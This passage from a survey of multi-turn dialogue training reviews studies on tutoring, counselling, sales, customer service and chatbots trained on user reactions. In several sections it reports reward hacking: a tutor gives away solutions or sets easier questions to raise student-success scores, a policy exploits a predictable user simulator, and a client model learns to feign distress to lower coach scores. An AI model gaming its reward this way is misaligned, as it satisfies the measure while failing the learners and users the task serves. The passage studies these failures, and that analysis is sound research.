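In the Education Dialogue experiment, the policy played a teacher explaining a topic to a simulated student. Students differed in how they liked to learn, such as through discussion or lectures, and the teacher did not know their preferences in advance. Google's Gemini Ultra wrote the original conversations and later compared pairs of new ones. It was instructed to favour clear, enthusiastic teaching that left room for questions.

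The table shows how often Gemini preferred one method's conversations to another's. MTPO-τ is a variant that generates its training conversations from a mixture of the policy and the reference model, which makes them more varied.

| Comparison | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| MTPO-τ over reward model for whole conversations | 71% | 86% |
| MTPO-τ over reward model for single turns | 72% | 93% or 95% |
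| Reward model for whole conversations over one for single turns | 55% | 82% |

(The paper's two figures for one comparison add up to more than 100%, hence the two values.)

Comparing whole conversations improved both methods, and using the direct preference model improved results further. With a smaller judge, Flan-T5 XL, the order was the same but the gaps were narrower, and MTPO-τ beat whole-conversation reward maximisation in 59% of comparisons.

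Lang and colleagues also tried to improve single-turn feedback by continuing the conversation from each of two candidate replies and comparing the endings. Whole-conversation reward maximisation still beat a reward model trained this way in 59% of comparisons judged by Flan-T5. One likely reason is that the continuations came from an earlier policy, so they became less representative as training changed how the teacher would continue.

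The advantage of whole-conversation training over single-turn training also depended on which model they were compared against. With Flan-T5 as the judge, the whole-conversation version of reward maximisation won 60% of its direct comparisons with the single-turn version, but it beat the supervised starting model only 79% of the time, compared with 84% for the single-turn version.

Gemini provided both the training labels and the final verdicts, so these results measure how well each method learned Gemini's preferences. They do not show whether human students would learn more, or whether the teacher's replies became more fluent or coherent.

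The other experiment, Car Dealer, had an explicit reward. The policy sold a car to a simulated customer, and a language model extracted the sale price from the transcript. Lang and colleagues used the prices directly and also used the Bradley-Terry formula to turn them into comparisons. The table gives the average reward over five runs.

| Source of feedback | Reward maximisation | MTPO |
|---|---|---|
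| Sale price, or comparisons calculated from it | 58.4 | 57.1 |
| Model fitted to comparisons | 53.2 | 58.6 |

With access to the price, reward maximisation did slightly better than MTPO, by a margin larger than the reported uncertainty of 0.2 to 0.3 points. When both methods relied on models fitted to comparisons, MTPO led by 5.4 points and equalled the policy trained on actual prices.

With a checkable outcome, reward maximisation no longer needed a reward model, which improved its result by about five points. The checkable outcome didn't help MTPO. Lang and colleagues suggest that the reward model did worse because a model that compares two conversations may generalise better than one that scores each separately. Preference cycles cannot be the cause, because the comparisons followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly.

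These policies were all T5 models, a 2020 design, and even the larger had only 3 billion parameters. Lang and colleagues call the work a proof of concept. More recent experiments with larger models have mostly compared ways of maximising a score, and few include preferences between long stretches of conversation.

### Service calls with an unreliable reward

Real customer service calls rarely come with a record of the correct result, so developers often use a learned reward model even though the task seems well suited to checkable rewards. In *DVPO*, Zhu, Xi and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant that answers phone calls on its owner's behalf, about matters such as a laundry bill or a currency trade. They fitted a reward model to 36,000 labelled examples, and a significant share of its judgements were wrong. They then used this reward model to train Qwen3-8B with several algorithms.

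GPT-4o scored the trained models on three measures:

- Task completion is whether the assistant achieved what the user wanted from the call.
- Ask completion is whether it dealt with the details of the query.
- Goal completion, despite its name, covers the fluency, coherence and appropriateness of the replies.

The table gives the average for each measure across five kinds of service, calculated from the paper's detailed results.

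| Training | Task completion | Ask completion | Fluency, coherence and appropriateness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.5 | 94.5 | 92.8 | 86.3 |
| GRPO | 41.2 | 16.5 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| Dr. GRPO | 38.1 | 62.3 | 68.8 | 56.4 |
| PPO | 71.8 | 93.3 | 90.5 | 85.2 |
| DVPO | 73.7 | 94.7 | 92.0 | 86.8 |

GRPO reduced both task completion and language quality. Dr. GRPO, which omits division by the group's standard deviation, harmed the replies less but completed even fewer tasks. PPO's scores stayed close to their starting values. DVPO, the researchers' own method, improved task completion by 2.2 points but slightly lowered the score for fluency and coherence.

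Zhu and colleagues attribute GRPO's collapse to noisy rewards. GRPO can amplify noise, but that alone doesn't explain the collapse, because models they trained with GRPO on maths and science questions with partly wrong labels did slightly better than the starting model. The learned dialogue reward may have been easier to exploit, or the settings may have been poorly suited to dialogue. The researchers also limited the number of training steps because some methods got much worse with more training.

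DVPO changes PPO's value model to predict 200 points on the range of possible rewards rather than a single expected reward, and averages the predictions of three such networks. Extra terms in the training loss narrow the low end of the range to reduce the influence of wrongly harsh rewards. They also keep the high end wide so that the policy still tries promising replies. DVPO then averages the range to get one advantage per token and updates the policy as PPO does.

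A more cautious version of PPO used the lowest of several value estimates. Training looked stable and the reward kept rising, but on unfamiliar tasks the model often wrote long, incoherent answers. It also did not follow the required format, so Zhu and colleagues could not include it in the dialogue results.

To check GPT-4o's ratings, four professional annotators rated fluency and coherence in a separate set of 1,110 samples. Their average was 4.53 out of 5, and GPT-4o's was 4.51. The close averages are reassuring, but the annotators and GPT-4o may still have scored the same conversations differently.

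### Planning a sale before writing the reply

*Decoupling Strategy and Execution in Task-Focused Dialogue via Goal-Oriented Preference Optimization* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) separates strategy from wording, as the negotiation model did, but for online shopping. In its method, GOPO, one model reads the conversation and picks a sequence of up to five skills from a fixed list. A second model writes the reply and must follow that sequence.

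The name suggests training on preferences, but GOPO uses no pairwise comparisons. The planning model's reward measures how closely its sequence matches one that a teacher model wrote in advance. If the teacher listed $n$ skills, its first choice has a relevance of $n$, its second $n-1$, and so on, while a skill missing from its list has a relevance of 0. For chosen skills $p_1, p_2, \dots$ and teacher's skills $t_1, t_2, \dots$ the reward is

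$$\frac{\sum_i \big(2^{\mathrm{rel}(p_i)}-1\big)/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_j \big(2^{\mathrm{rel}(t_j)}-1\big)/\log_2(j+1)}$$

Suppose the teacher's sequence is to ask what the customer needs, recommend a product and explain delivery. A policy that asks and then recommends, but leaves out delivery, receives a reward of about 0.95. If it recommends before asking, it receives 0.79. The reply-writing model's reward is a weighted sum of GPT-4's scores for several qualities, so both models maximise scalar rewards.

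The reward used by Xu and colleagues has two parts, agreement with a teacher and approval from GPT-4. They describe it as tied to business results, but neither part depends on whether a customer bought anything, so the usual problems with learned judgement remain.

The GOPO paper introduces a measure of task success that gives credit for matching the customer's requirements, providing information and guiding the customer towards a next step, with less credit the more turns the assistant takes. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, GOPO scored 0.924 and PPO 0.858 on one shopping dataset. On MultiWOZ, a public collection of conversations about bookings and similar tasks, the scores were much closer, at 0.754 for GOPO and 0.750 for PPO. The two methods differed in both their rewards and the number of models involved, so the comparison does not show which change helped.

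An ablation isolates the planner's effect better. Removing the planner from a 14-billion-parameter version lowered task success from 0.851 to 0.802 on one shop's conversations, and an LLM judge's rating of the replies fell from 7.46 to 6.47, even though the replies shared more wording with the reference answers. Without the planner, the assistant was better at producing typical customer service language but moved the conversation forward less effectively. On another dataset, removing the planner reduced task success by only 0.01.

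The researchers measured coherence as part of a broader score for user experience, but they compared GOPO on that score only with large general models such as Gemini 2.5. The results therefore do not show whether GOPO's replies were more coherent than PPO's.

### Getting what you want without a quarrel

A person sometimes wants to achieve a goal without harming a relationship, such as getting a friend to lend them money or a slow player to speed up in a board game. In *SocialRL*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained policies for such conversations with PPO, using LLM judges to assess each conversation for goal achievement and its effect on the relationship.

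The policy also received a smaller reward after every turn. A reward model generated two to four yes-or-no criteria for each of six qualities, including progress towards the goal, sensitivity to the other person and coherence with the conversation. The score for each quality was the share of its criteria that the turn met. The weights changed during the conversation, with rapport counting more early on and the goal counting more in the middle.

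With these rewards held the same, PPO achieved its goals 9.9 percentage points more often than a multi-turn form of GRPO and scored 0.08 higher on relationship change, on a scale from -1 to 1. Both methods trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on fresh conversations, and GPT-5.5 played the other person in the test. This comparison isolates the algorithm's effect better than the service-call experiment does, but it covers two ways of maximising a score and does not include DPO.

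Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to how each method judges a turn. PPO compares the final reward with the value model's prediction, while GRPO compares it with the group's average. Suppose that by the fifth turn one conversation is going well, with an expected final reward of 0.9, and another is close to failure, at 0.2. The group average is 0.55. In the good conversation, the policy makes a tactless remark and ends with a reward of 0.7. GRPO encourages the remark, because 0.7 is above average, while PPO discourages it, because 0.7 is below 0.9. In the bad conversation, an apology raises the final reward to 0.4. GRPO discourages the apology and PPO encourages it.

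These errors tend to cancel out over many samples, but they make training noisier, and Wang and colleagues show that this noise grows with the differences between conversations at the same turn. This may help explain why GRPO worked well in ordinary chat training, where every reply in a group answers the same message, so the group's average is a fair standard. In a long conversation, replies at the same turn may answer very different messages. PPO's advantage depends on an accurate value model, though.

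The study also included SDPO, which applies DPO to preferred and rejected segments of a conversation. The table gives average results for the Qwen model against four partners, with relationship change multiplied by 100. SOTOPIA-π contains two-person scenarios, and AgentSense scenarios come from film and television scripts.

| Training | SOTOPIA-π goals | SOTOPIA-π relationship | AgentSense goals | AgentSense relationship |
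|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 31.1 | 58.4% | 35.9 |
| Imitation of expert conversations | 47.4% | 29.2 | 61.8% | 38.6 |
| SDPO (preference pairs) | 43.9% | 31.0 | 61.3% | 39.4 |
| Sotopia-RL (scores for single replies, GRPO) | 48.6% | 26.0 | 64.1% | 38.9 |
| ArCHer (score for the final result) | 41.6% | 29.4 | 55.9% | 34.6 |
| SocialRL (scores for turns and the result, PPO) | 52.3% | 35.8 | 66.7% | 42.7 |

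Methods trained on scalar rewards did not consistently beat those trained on preference pairs. SocialRL did best on every measure, but SDPO, a pairwise method, achieved more goals than ArCHer, which used only the final result as its reward. Sotopia-RL achieved more goals than SDPO but did worse on relationships, especially on SOTOPIA-π. The methods also differed in their rewards and training data, so the table does not isolate the effect of training on pairs rather than scalar rewards.

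In a check of 100 conversations, the judges' ratings correlated with people's at 0.93 for goals and 0.95 for relationships. Even so, a social goal is harder to check than a sale price. In the board-game scenario, the untrained model's slow opponent proposed a one-minute limit for each turn. The judge gave the model zero for its goal because, according to Wang and colleagues, the solution had come from the opponent. A judge that scored only whether play would speed up might have counted the conversation as a success.

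### Checking the database

Some service tasks do allow an exact check. In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) built 20,000 tasks in which the policy talks to a user and changes records in a database. At the end, a program compares the database with the correct final state. For the stranded passenger, the check would pass only if the booking had moved to the right flight and nothing else had changed.

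A policy can't pass this check by claiming to have moved the booking when it hasn't. Long, flattering or confident replies also earn no reward by themselves, because no judge reads them. The check therefore prevents several kinds of reward hacking that affect learned rewards.

It still has the weakness that the negotiation agents revealed. A rude or repetitive conversation gets a full score if the booking is right, and so does one that gives the passenger false information about something the database doesn't record. Zeng and colleagues also set the KL penalty to zero, so no term in the reinforcement learning objective kept the policy's language close to the reference model's.

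A correct final state can hide mistakes made along the way. If a policy deletes a booking and later restores it, ordinary GRPO encourages both actions equally. Zeng and colleagues measured how each turn changed the distance from the correct state, and subtracted a penalty from the advantage of any turn that increased it. If the conversation's advantage is 0.8 and the deletion's penalty is 0.5, the deletion's advantage becomes 0.3, so training still encourages it, but less strongly. Training would discourage the deletion only if the penalty were larger than the conversation's advantage.

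This change made training faster and improved results on τ²-Bench, a benchmark of retail, airline and telecom customer service that uses the same kind of check. The gain was larger for a model with 8 billion parameters than for one with 32 billion. The larger model's success rate rose from 40.7% to 62.7% after supervised training on about 3,000 conversations, and then to 79.5% after reinforcement learning. Supervised training on all 20,000 verified conversations reached 77.5%, and for the smaller model it did slightly better than reinforcement learning (72.1% compared with 71.8%). The exact reward mainly reduced the number of example conversations needed to reach similar results.

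Reliability was another weakness. On retail tasks, the larger supervised model succeeded in 81.6% of single attempts, but it succeeded in all four attempts at the same task only 56.1% of the time. It might therefore process a customer's refund correctly once and then get an identical request wrong.

### Learning to please a simulated customer

Training on whole conversations takes far more conversations than people could provide, so researchers use a user simulator. Even if the final check is exact, the policy may exploit the simulator by learning phrases that draw out extra hints or more favourable answers. A real customer may not respond to those phrases in the same way.

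Zeng and colleagues tested how the simulator's variety affects training by changing its temperature, a setting that controls how often a language model departs from its most likely wording. At 0.1 the simulated user was very predictable, and at 1.0 it varied much more. The policy trained with the predictable user earned higher rewards, and earned them sooner, but its performance on τ²-Bench deteriorated. The policy trained with the more varied user remained robust.

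The pattern resembles reward hacking, although the reward scored the database without error. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the policy had adapted to regularities in the simulator's behaviour. A less troubling explanation is that the simulated user was predictable, so the policy was trained on too few ways of making a request. Both could be true, and the reward curves alone are not enough to tell them apart.

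More varied wording also may not make a simulator behave like a person. A language model can phrase a request in many ways and still be more patient than most customers, or give its booking number more readily. Peng and colleagues' gains in conversation length, for example, were much smaller with people than with simulated users. The benchmark that showed the benefit of a varied simulator also used simulated users, and Zeng and colleagues ran their own models on it with DeepSeek-V3.2, which had also played the user in training. Testing both policies with human customers, or at least with a simulator built on a different model, would show how much of the benefit carries over.

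## Counselling and teaching conversations judged against a professional standard

A counsellor or teacher can get the right result in a way their profession would reject. A tutor can give a student the correct solution by dictating it, and a counsellor can keep the conversation on a client's drinking by lecturing them. Professional standards therefore cover how the practitioner conducts the conversation, and they usually contain several requirements that can conflict. Developers have to combine these requirements into preference pairs or a score, and how they do so affects which requirement the model fails to meet when they conflict.

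### Motivational interviewing

Much of the research on counselling uses motivational interviewing, a method for helping people change habits such as drinking or smoking. Clients usually have mixed feelings about changing, and the counsellor draws out clients' own reasons for change instead of supplying arguments. When a client argues for staying the same, which practitioners call sustain talk, the counsellor tries to "roll with resistance" by reflecting the client's view accurately, respecting their right to decide, and keeping the possibility of change open. A counsellor can fail by confronting the client, for example with warnings or unrequested advice. The opposite failure is to capitulate by agreeing that no change is needed or dropping the subject.

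Chen, Shen and Tang (2026), in *Rolling With Resistance*, tested whether training a model against one of these failures pushes it towards the other. They used two scales from 0 to 3, both derived from a standard manual for rating motivational interviewing. A reply scores 0 for goal persistence if it abandons the change the client came to discuss, and 3 if it keeps that change in view and opens a next step. It scores 0 for relational attunement if it argues with the client or gives orders, and 3 if it reflects the client's underlying feeling or explicitly respects their freedom to choose. A reply counts as rolling with resistance if it scores at least 2 on both scales.

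The conversations came from AnnoMI, a collection of 133 counselling transcripts with expert labels. Chen and colleagues took 452 points where a client had just argued against change, and kept 142 of them, on separate topics, for testing. They built sets of DPO pairs that shared a pool of preferred replies. The rejected replies were all capitulations in one set and all confrontations in another. Many of them came from the model they were about to train. All the main runs used DPO, so the experiment tests the effect of the rejected replies and does not compare DPO with reward maximisation.

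The synthetic replies, training labels and final judgements each came from a different model family, so no model graded its own work. The final judge compared a trained model's reply with the original model's and chose which better maintained the goal and, separately, which better respected the client's autonomy. The table gives the win rates for Qwen3-8B, where 0.5 means no difference from the original model.

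| Change to Qwen3-8B | Goal persistence | Attunement |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instruction in the prompt, no training | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on preferred replies | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| DPO against capitulation | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| DPO against an even mixture of both | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| DPO against confrontation | 0.40 | 0.61 |

### Why penalising confrontation weakened the goal

Training against confrontation made Qwen3-8B's replies more attuned to clients but less persistent. In one test conversation, a client says they don't drink quickly and have five or six beers over an evening. The original model points out that this can still be binge drinking and asks how the client feels about it. The trained model calls the remark a good point and agrees that how they drink matters more than the total. Across the test set, the share of replies with directive phrases such as "you should" fell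 from 31% to 22%, while replies stayed about the same length.

The training pairs did not reward lower goal persistence. In one that Chen and colleagues print, both replies score 3 for goal persistence, and the rejected one scores lower only on attunement because it tells the client to set a quit date. But the phrases that push a client are often the same ones that keep the conversation on the subject, so making them less likely reduces both pressure and goal persistence. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.05 gave the policy more freedom and increased the trade-off. Goal persistence fell to 0.26 and attunement rose to 0.73, though that result comes from a single run.

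A one-sentence instruction raised attunement more than any of the DPO runs did. The instruction was to reflect the client's position without arguing while keeping the session's direction open. Goal persistence was 0.45 with this instruction (95% interval 0.37 to 0.53), so the instruction may have lowered it less than DPO did, or not at all. Chen and colleagues conclude that preference training, not attunement itself, causes the loss of goal persistence. However, their supervised run used no rejected replies and still lost more goal persistence than any DPO run in the table, so the style of the preferred replies may be partly responsible.

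The other two models also lost goal persistence. After training against confrontation, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.39 for goal persistence and 0.51 for attunement, so it lost persistence with almost no gain in attunement. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.38 and 0.55. Chen and colleagues trained each of the three models three times, and goal persistence fell below 0.5 in all nine runs.

Penalising capitulation had very little effect because the models seldom capitulated. Before training, 8.5% of Qwen3's sampled replies were capitulations and 35% were confrontations. The corresponding figures were 7% and 24% for Llama, and 3% and 60% for Qwen2.5. The evidence that the penalty had little effect is weaker for Llama and Qwen2.5, whose capitulation sets contained only 47 and 20 pairs. Llama's goal persistence drifted down to 0.43.

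Chen and colleagues also report that training with scripted rejected replies, which the model had not written itself, did not change the model's behaviour, even though it learned to rank about 80% of the pairs correctly. This fits the wider evidence for training on a model's own replies. However, an appendix reports the same win rates for a pilot run with one pass through the data and a lower learning rate, and attributes them to too small an update. The comparison therefore cannot show whether the source of the replies made the difference.

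They recommend a training signal that discourages both failures at once. Their even mixture did not achieve this, because its results fell between those of the two one-sided sets. For models that rarely capitulate, developers may need pairs in which the preferred reply sticks to the goal more firmly than the model already does.

### How far to trust the two scales

Three people with two years of counselling training checked the judge's judgements. They agreed with each other moderately on attunement (0.42, where 0 is chance) but barely on goal persistence (0.13), partly because one gave high marks for pushing the client. In side-by-side comparisons, their majority verdict matched the judge's in 76% of decided cases for goal persistence and 71% for attunement. The judge is therefore useful for measuring average differences between models but not for grading a particular reply.

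The drop in goal persistence was also too small to show in Qwen3's average absolute score, which stayed at about 2.92 out of 3. It appeared only in side-by-side comparisons. More persistence is also not always better. When the labelling judge scored real counsellors, those in sessions that experts considered poor averaged 1.95 for goal persistence, compared with 1.66 in good sessions. The difference in attunement was much larger, with averages of 0.49 in poor sessions and 1.56 in good ones.

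Chen and colleagues judged replies from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, one reply at a time. A skilled counsellor may concede a point in one turn to return to it later, and a judge who sees only that turn might call that giving in.

### Judging a reply by what follows it

To give credit for such moves, developers can simulate the rest of the conversation before choosing the pair. In *Preference Tree Optimization*, Baruch, Butman and colleagues (2026) did this for motivational interviewing, with Llama-2-7B as the counsellor. At each turn, the counsellor model writes several candidate replies. From each candidate, it continues the conversation for up to five messages with GPT-3.5, which plays a patient who smokes or has obesity. GPT-3.5 then scores each continuation using two questionnaires, one on satisfaction with the session and one on the working alliance, which is the patient's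 relationship with the therapist. The best and worst candidates form a DPO pair if their average scores differ by at least 0.1.

The researchers repeated the cycle seven times, with and without the simulated continuations, and tested every version on 96 patient profiles.

| Counsellor | Session satisfaction | Working alliance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.52 | 3.39 | 3.45 |
| Best round without continuations | 3.97 | 3.59 | 3.78 |
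| Best round with continuations | 4.19 | 3.78 | 3.98 |

Both versions improved on the starting model, but the extra gain from looking ahead to continuations was statistically significant only for working alliance. The average score peaked in the fourth round without continuations and fell to 3.57 by the seventh, whereas with continuations it was highest in the last round. That late peak is a more encouraging sign than the gap between the two versions' best rounds.

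The questionnaires are a loose substitute for a professional standard. The second has 17 items, including whether the therapist shared its feelings and whether it took charge of the conversation, neither of which is a central aim of motivational interviewing. Two other items rate how well the therapist expresses itself, which is close to fluency, but averaging all the items hides those scores. GPT-3.5 also simulated the patients and produced both the training scores and the final scores, so the policy may have learned to act like a therapist that GPT-3.5 rates highly.

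### Pairs that must be at least as good on every scale

Averaging scores across scales lets a reply's strength on one scale offset a fault on another. Long, Fu and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* by accepting a pair only if the preferred reply is at least as good as the other on every scale and better on at least one.

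Suppose one reply scores 3 for goal persistence and 1 for attunement, and another scores 2 and 3. Their totals are 4 and 5, so a summed score ranks the second reply higher. Under the strict rule, neither reply beats the other because each is better on one scale, so the pair is dropped from training. The table shows the result of both rules for this pair and two others.

| First reply | Second reply | Preferred by total | Preferred by strict rule |
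|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (2, 3) | Second | Neither |
| (3, 0) | (1, 3) | Second | Neither |
| (3, 0) | (3, 3) | Second | Second |

By Chen and colleagues' definitions, the second row compares a confrontation with a capitulation. A summed score would train the policy towards capitulation on this pair, but the strict rule discards it. The rule also discards the first row, where one reply confronts the client and the other rolls with resistance, although most practitioners would find that choice easy. It keeps the third row, which resembles the printed training pair from the confrontation experiment. The strict rule might therefore not have prevented the loss of goal persistence, because a pair can be fair on both scales and still teach the model to avoid useful phrases.

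Long and colleagues chose the rule because they know of no clinical basis for weighting one scale against another. The rule leaves fewer usable pairs. If three scales were independent and never tied, only a quarter of random pairs would qualify. In practice, scores on different scales tend to rise and fall together, so the share is probably higher.

Their three scales cover encouraging change talk, softening sustain talk, and empathy. GPT-5.4-mini scores each coach reply from 1 to 5 on all three, after classifying the client's state of mind and labelling the purpose of every sentence in the reply. Each round grows a few trees of simulated conversation. The coach writes three candidate replies, the client gives three answers to each, and the process repeats, so four alternating steps produce 81 endings. On each scale, the value of a message $n$ is

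$$Q(n) = r(n) + \gamma \times \text{average } Q \text{ of the messages that follow } n$$

where $r(n)$ is the judge's score for a coach reply, or 0 for a client message, and $\gamma$ discounts later turns. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9. A question that scores 3 and leads to final coach replies averaging 5 is worth 7.05, because the discount applies once for the client's message and once for the coach's. A remark that scores 4 but leads to replies averaging 3 is worth 6.43, so the question wins on that scale.

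The client model is also trained with DPO, using the same rule in reverse. It learns to prefer messages after which the coach does worse, or at least no better, on every scale. The idea is that an unchanging client soon becomes too easy, and the coach's candidate replies then all score about the same.

### What the harder client taught the coach

Long and colleagues trained a coach, a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters, for 13 rounds. They compared it with GPT-5.5, which received either the same instructions or longer ones containing the judge's full scoring rules. Averaged over four types of simulated client, the trained coach scored 4.24, while GPT-5.5 scored 3.99 with the rules and 3.73 without them. The supervised model that the coach started from scored 2.77. Faults such as unrequested advice appeared in 0.3% of the trained coach's sentences, compared with about 12% for GPT-5.5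 under either set of instructions.

Most of the trained coach's lead over GPT-5.5 with the rules came from one client, a version of the client model from the eighth round of training. The lead with that client was 0.92 points. It was less than 0.1 with two of the three unfamiliar types of client, and the trained coach was slightly behind with the third, who was ambivalent about change. The researchers had picked the round-12 coach because it scored best with the eighth-round client.

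The test of whether the client needed to learn used the same client. A coach trained with an unchanging client reached 3.10 in round 12, while the jointly trained coach reached 4.25. Joint training therefore prepared the coach much better for a difficult client of that kind, but the result leaves open how the two coaches would compare with clients neither had met.

The client model also learned to lower the coach's scores by expressing distress. Under the scoring rules, a coach who raises the subject of change with a distressed client can score no more than 2 for encouraging change talk. Distress lowered the coach's scores more reliably than argument did, and the share of client turns that were mainly emotional rose from 14% at the start to about 83% by the eighth round. The training therefore produced many distressed clients and few with mixed feelings, who are the usual subject of motivational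 interviewing.

A trained practitioner compared 80 of the reply pairs without seeing the judge's choices and agreed with the judge on 62. Agreement fell from 90% in the third round to 65% in the ninth, then recovered to 75% in the twelfth. Long and colleagues think the replies became harder to separate as the coach improved. They had selected the pairs with the largest score gaps, so agreement on ordinary training pairs could well be lower. The practitioner did not rate the finished coach, and GPT-5.4-mini judged both the training pairs and the results.

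Baruch et al. and Long et al. used different starting models, judges and simulated clients, so their results do not show whether the strict rule works better than an average. Testing this would require two runs that differ only in how they select pairs.

### Addiction counselling over several sessions

A counsellor who meets a client repeatedly also has to remember earlier plans and deal with setbacks. In *ChatThero*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained a counselling model for people recovering from addiction, using simulated patients who face new pressures between sessions. They first fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with supervised learning, then applied DPO to replies that GPT-4o had ranked for empathy, clinical relevance, safety and concreteness.

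The second stage hardly changed the ratings of the replies. Empathy rose from 4.90 to 4.93 out of 5 and the choice of strategy from 4.66 to 4.75. It had a larger effect on speed, with simulated patients reaching a motivation score of 4 out of 5 after 26% of the conversation, compared with 48% before DPO. The speedup may reflect better timing, or the policy may have learned what persuades a simulated patient. Patients with the strongest resistance still lost much of their progress between sessions.

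### A tutor that asks easier questions

Teaching can be judged partly by whether a student answers a maths problem correctly, a check that counselling lacks. In the Education Dialogue experiment, the teacher learned only from a judge's opinion of the lesson, but in two studies of maths tutoring the reward also depended on the student's success.

Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, used DPO. For each turn in a set of tutoring conversations, they collected replies from human tutors, GPT-4o and two smaller models. A separate model predicted the probability $p$ that the student's next answer would be correct. GPT-4o rated the reply's teaching quality, which they rescaled to a number $q$ between 0 and 1. The combined score was

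$$w\,p + (1-w)\,q$$

with $w$ normally at 0.5. Two replies formed a pair if their scores differed by more than 0.1, which gave about 9,700 training pairs. The tutor, Llama 3.1 8B, first learned to imitate GPT-4o's replies and then trained on the pairs.

| Tutor | Predicted chance of a correct next answer | Teaching quality (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Human tutors | 45% | 6.97 |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 9.40 |
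| Llama after imitating GPT-4o | 47% | 8.93 |
| Llama after DPO | 65% | 9.37 |

The DPO tutor achieved this mainly by setting smaller tasks. In one problem, a shopkeeper buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 for half a dozen, and the student has miscalculated the profit. GPT-4o works out the profit on half a dozen and asks the student to recalculate the total. The DPO tutor asks only for half of $50. The predicted chance that the student answers correctly is 59% after GPT-4o's reply and 84% after the DPO tutor's, and both replies get full marks for teaching quality. Their combined scores are about 0.80 and 0.92, far enough apart to form a training pair.

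Breaking a problem into steps is good teaching, but an easier question also raises the score even when the student has learned nothing. The teaching rating partly guards against this. As the researchers increased the weight on correct answers, the predicted success rate generally rose and teaching quality generally fell. The trained tutor was also sometimes incoherent when students were partly right, ignoring their progress and criticising something unrelated to their last message.

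Two university students compared 50 turns and rated the DPO tutor above GPT-4o and the human tutors. But their ratings hardly agreed, with correlations of 0.06 on which reply would lead to a correct answer and 0.15 on teaching quality. No real students used the tutor, which Scarlatos and colleagues call the most significant limitation of their work.

### A tutor that gives the answer away

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B as a tutor. The tutor holds eight conversations about each problem with a simulated student, Llama 3.1 8B. After each conversation, the student attempts the problem several times. LLM judges check the transcript to see whether the tutor gave away the solution and whether its help was appropriate. The reward is the share of the student's attempts that are correct, minus a penalty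 $\lambda$ if any judge rejects the conversation.

Suppose good hints lead to correct answers half the time, while giving away the solution always does. Hints earn 0.5, and giving the solution away earns $1 - \lambda$. With $\lambda$ at 0.25, giving the solution away earns more (0.75), but with $\lambda$ at 0.75 it earns only 0.25, so the policy does better by giving hints.

As expected, the tutor trained without the penalty revealed the solution in 89.5% of test conversations, and the student's success rate rose by 36 percentage points. The measure of success was exact, but the policy had learned to satisfy it without teaching. With $\lambda$ at 0.75, the tutor revealed the solution in 10.6% of conversations, and the student's success rate still rose by 25 points.

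Rewarding the judges' approval alone was not enough either. In a variant where the tutor planned its replies in hidden notes, rewarding both the student's success and the judges' approval raised the student's success rate by 20.5 points. Rewarding only approval raised it by 7.6 points, although the tutor then revealed even fewer solutions.

A larger penalty did not always reduce the share of revealed solutions, which was higher with $\lambda$ at 1 (18.4%) than at 0.75. This suggests that results vary from run to run. The student also still had access to the conversation when it answered the problem it had just discussed. A person might solve a problem under those conditions but be unable to solve a similar one the next day.

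### Where both methods trained the same model

None of the four counselling studies above trains one model with both DPO and reward maximisation. Baldo and colleagues maximised a score, but they used a different model and test, so their result can't be compared directly with the DPO results. The closest comparison is the simulated therapy experiment in *TherapyGym*, where GRPO beat offline DPO.

For teaching, Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues compared their GRPO tutor with versions of the same model trained by supervised fine-tuning and by a multi-turn form of DPO. The table also gives a teaching score from a reward model that was not used in the GRPO training.

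| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Gain in student success (points) | Solution revealed | Teaching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3 | 29.3% | -0.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.9 | 36.0% | -0.3 |
| Multi-turn DPO | 16.4 | 35.6% | 0.2 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 36.2 | 89.5% | -2.8 |
| GRPO, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 30.9 | 25.1% | 2.7 |
| GRPO, $\lambda = 0.75$ | 25.3 | 10.6% | 3.9 |

With a penalty of 0.5 or 0.75, GRPO did better than DPO on all three measures. DPO helped students more than the untrained model did, but it also revealed the solution more often. The researchers describe DPO methods as training on static data, while their own tutor learned from fresh conversations, so the gap can't be attributed to the algorithm alone. The reward made a larger difference than the method. Without the penalty, GRPO had by far the lowest teaching score in the table.

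## Evidence from chatbots in public use

In most experiments so far, the feedback came from hired annotators, language models or simulated users. Public chatbots can collect it from their users, who can put a heart or a thumbs-up on a reply, ask for another version, or stop writing. These reactions usually concern a single reply rather than a pair, and most replies receive none.

Companies check the results with A/B tests, in which they randomly assign users to different versions of a chatbot and compare what the users do. These tests cover real conversations, and far more of them than a laboratory study can. But they compare whole versions, so they show the effect of a training method only if nothing else differs between the versions.

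### Hearts as a reward

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's assistant, Meta AI, to earn "love" reactions, the hearts that users can leave on a message. They chose hearts over thumbs-up partly because hearts better predicted whether new users would still be active in their second week. When a user's heart ratio on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This is a correlation, and people who already like the chatbot may both give more hearts and come back more often.

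Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart. The researchers therefore built a training set of a million replies in which 10% had one, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on it. This reward model estimates the probability that a reply will receive a heart, given up to ten turns of conversation. It learned from yes-or-no labels on single replies, not from comparisons between replies to the same message.

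Its average scores for ten versions of the chatbot had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in hearts during live tests. The researchers had not trained any of those versions to earn hearts, so the result did not show how reliable the score would be once a policy was trained to raise it.

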